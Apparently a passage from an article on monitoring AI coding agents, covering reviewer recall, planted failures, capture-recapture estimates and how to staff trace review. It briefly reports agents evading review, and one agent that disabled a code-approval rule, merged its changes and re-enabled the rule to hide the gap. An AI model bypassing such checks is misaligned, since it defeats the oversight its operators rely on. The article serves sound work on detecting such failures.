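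The sample also has to be random, and it describes only the runs it came from. In Transluce's public sessions, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent evaded review. If that user had joined a week later, a sample taken before then would have given a much lower rate of these cases.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted failures

A team can't estimate recall from ordinary work alone, because nobody knows which failures everyone missed. An ordinary sample also contains too few failures for a reliable estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of which are defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower measured recall by 50 percentage points.

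Planted failures solve this problem by adding cases with known answers. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20, estimated recall is 80%, but the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%. If the reviewer finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71–87%. Teams should therefore pool results over weeks before they judge an individual reviewer.

Teams should add planted cases at the recording stage, before the AI auditor reads anything. A team that adds them only to the human queue learns nothing about failures that never reach the queue. If the auditor catches 95% of failures and the human reader recognises 80% of those, the whole process catches only 76%.

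Real failures from earlier months are probably the best cases to plant, because artificial ones may be too easy to spot. The team has to exclude planted cases from its published failure rates and should limit their number so that reviewers don't start to expect a failure in every other run.

### Estimating what two readers both missed

Another method, capture-recapture, needs no planted cases. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching and tagging some animals, releasing them, and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists estimating faults in large programs among the method's other uses.

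Suppose two people independently read the same traces. Reader A finds 20 failed runs, reader B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists.

1. A found 10 of B's 15 failures, so A's recall is about two thirds.
2. If A's 20 failures are two thirds of the total, there are about 30 in all.
3. Together the readers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain.

The estimated total is A's count times B's count, divided by the number both found. With counts this small, the true total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36, even if chance is the only source of error. Software inspectors have used such estimates to decide whether to keep looking for defects, but according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), they need at least four inspectors to get suitable results.

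The larger problem is that some failures are easier to find than others. If these traces contained another 20 failures that neither reader could recognise, for instance because a tool falsely reported success, the two lists and the estimate of 30 would stay the same, but the true total would be 50. Agents' traces probably contain many such failures, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

The same problem arises if one "reader" is an AI auditor that misses the same subtle failures as people. Disease researchers partly solve it by combining cases from voluntary testing with a random sample of the population. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls this sample an "anchor stream". Because it is random, who is in it doesn't depend on who came forward for testing.

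In trace review, the AI auditor's flags correspond to voluntary testing. Suppose people confirm 80 failures among the flagged runs. They also read a random tenth of all runs and find three failures that the auditor did not flag. Each of those three represents about ten unflagged failures, so the estimated total is 80 + 3/0.1 = 110. This estimate accounts for failures the auditor missed, but not for those that people also can't recognise.

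### Staffing a review of 10,000 runs a day

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them bad. Its AI auditor is as accurate as the one in the earlier false-alarm example, so it flags 590 runs, 95 of them bad. A reviewer spends ten minutes on the cited steps of each flagged run. If this check keeps 80% of the 95 bad runs and 10% of the 495 false alarms, about 126 runs are left for a closer reading.

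| Task | Runs per day | Time for each | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the cited steps in flagged runs | 590 | 10 minutes | 98 |
| Read the remaining suspicious runs | 126 | 40 minutes | 84 |
| Read random unflagged runs | 100 | 40 minutes | 67 |
| Have a second person read a fifth of the above 226 | 45 | 40 minutes | 30 |
| Review planted failures | 10 | 40 minutes | 7 |
| Investigate serious incidents | 2 | 8 hours | 16 |
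| Total | | | 302 |

If each person can read carefully for six hours a day, this takes about 50 reviewers. Reading all 10,000 runs at 40 minutes each would take more than 1,100.

The 40-minute figure comes from the annotators who labelled software traces for TRAIL, but the results of the ten-minute check are guesses. These guesses may well be optimistic, since people missed many wrong answers in the checklist study. However, a reviewer with a specific claim to check should have an easier job.

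Even on these assumptions, only 76 of the 100 bad runs get a close reading, because the AI auditor misses five and the ten-minute check discards another 19. A team that cares most about missed failures might do better to spend more time on the check than to buy a slightly better auditor.

Reducing false alarms would save the most work. If the auditor's false-positive rate fell from 5% to 1% with the same recall, the plan would need about 100 fewer hours a day. Broadening the definition of failure to include less severe cases would add work, since the queue would fill with them.

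Reading the 100 random runs is the only part of the plan that can reveal a type of failure the auditor never flags. Nearly all of these runs will be sound. If the auditor missed five failures among 9,410 unflagged runs, the team would find one or two in a month. Finding none in a month would suggest that fewer than about one in a thousand unflagged runs is bad, assuming the readers would have noticed a failure.

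### Rates, individual cases and incidents

The plan above is designed to catch failures, but a team that only wants to know how common they are needs far fewer hours. It could read 100 of the 590 flagged runs from a single day and 300 of that day's other runs, which would take about 270 hours once instead of 300 hours every day.

If 16 of the 100 flagged runs the team reads are bad, the whole flagged group contains about 94 bad runs. Even if all 300 unflagged runs it reads are sound, the unflagged group could have a failure rate as high as 1%, which would add up to about 94 more. The total is then between roughly 94 and 190, before allowing for chance in the flagged sample. Reading more unflagged runs would narrow this range, although the team will find most of the failures among the flagged ones.

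Catching every case is much harder, and reading traces can't achieve it when failures are subtle. A team that needs this should rely on checks outside the trace wherever it can. In one of Transluce's examples, an agent turned off the rule requiring someone to approve new code, merged its changes, and turned the rule back on. Software could block or report that settings change every time, so nobody would need to find it in a transcript. Reviewers can then concentrate on failures that simple rules can't detect.

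A team investigating a single incident already knows which run to start with, so random sampling is of little use. The team needs the complete trace, the related runs by other agents, and the files or databases the agents changed. A timeline like Transect's is probably most useful here, because the reviewer has a specific event to trace back from and time to check the labels against the source. Spending several days on one run may be reasonable after an agent has deleted a customer's data, but it would be unreasonable for a run in a daily queue.
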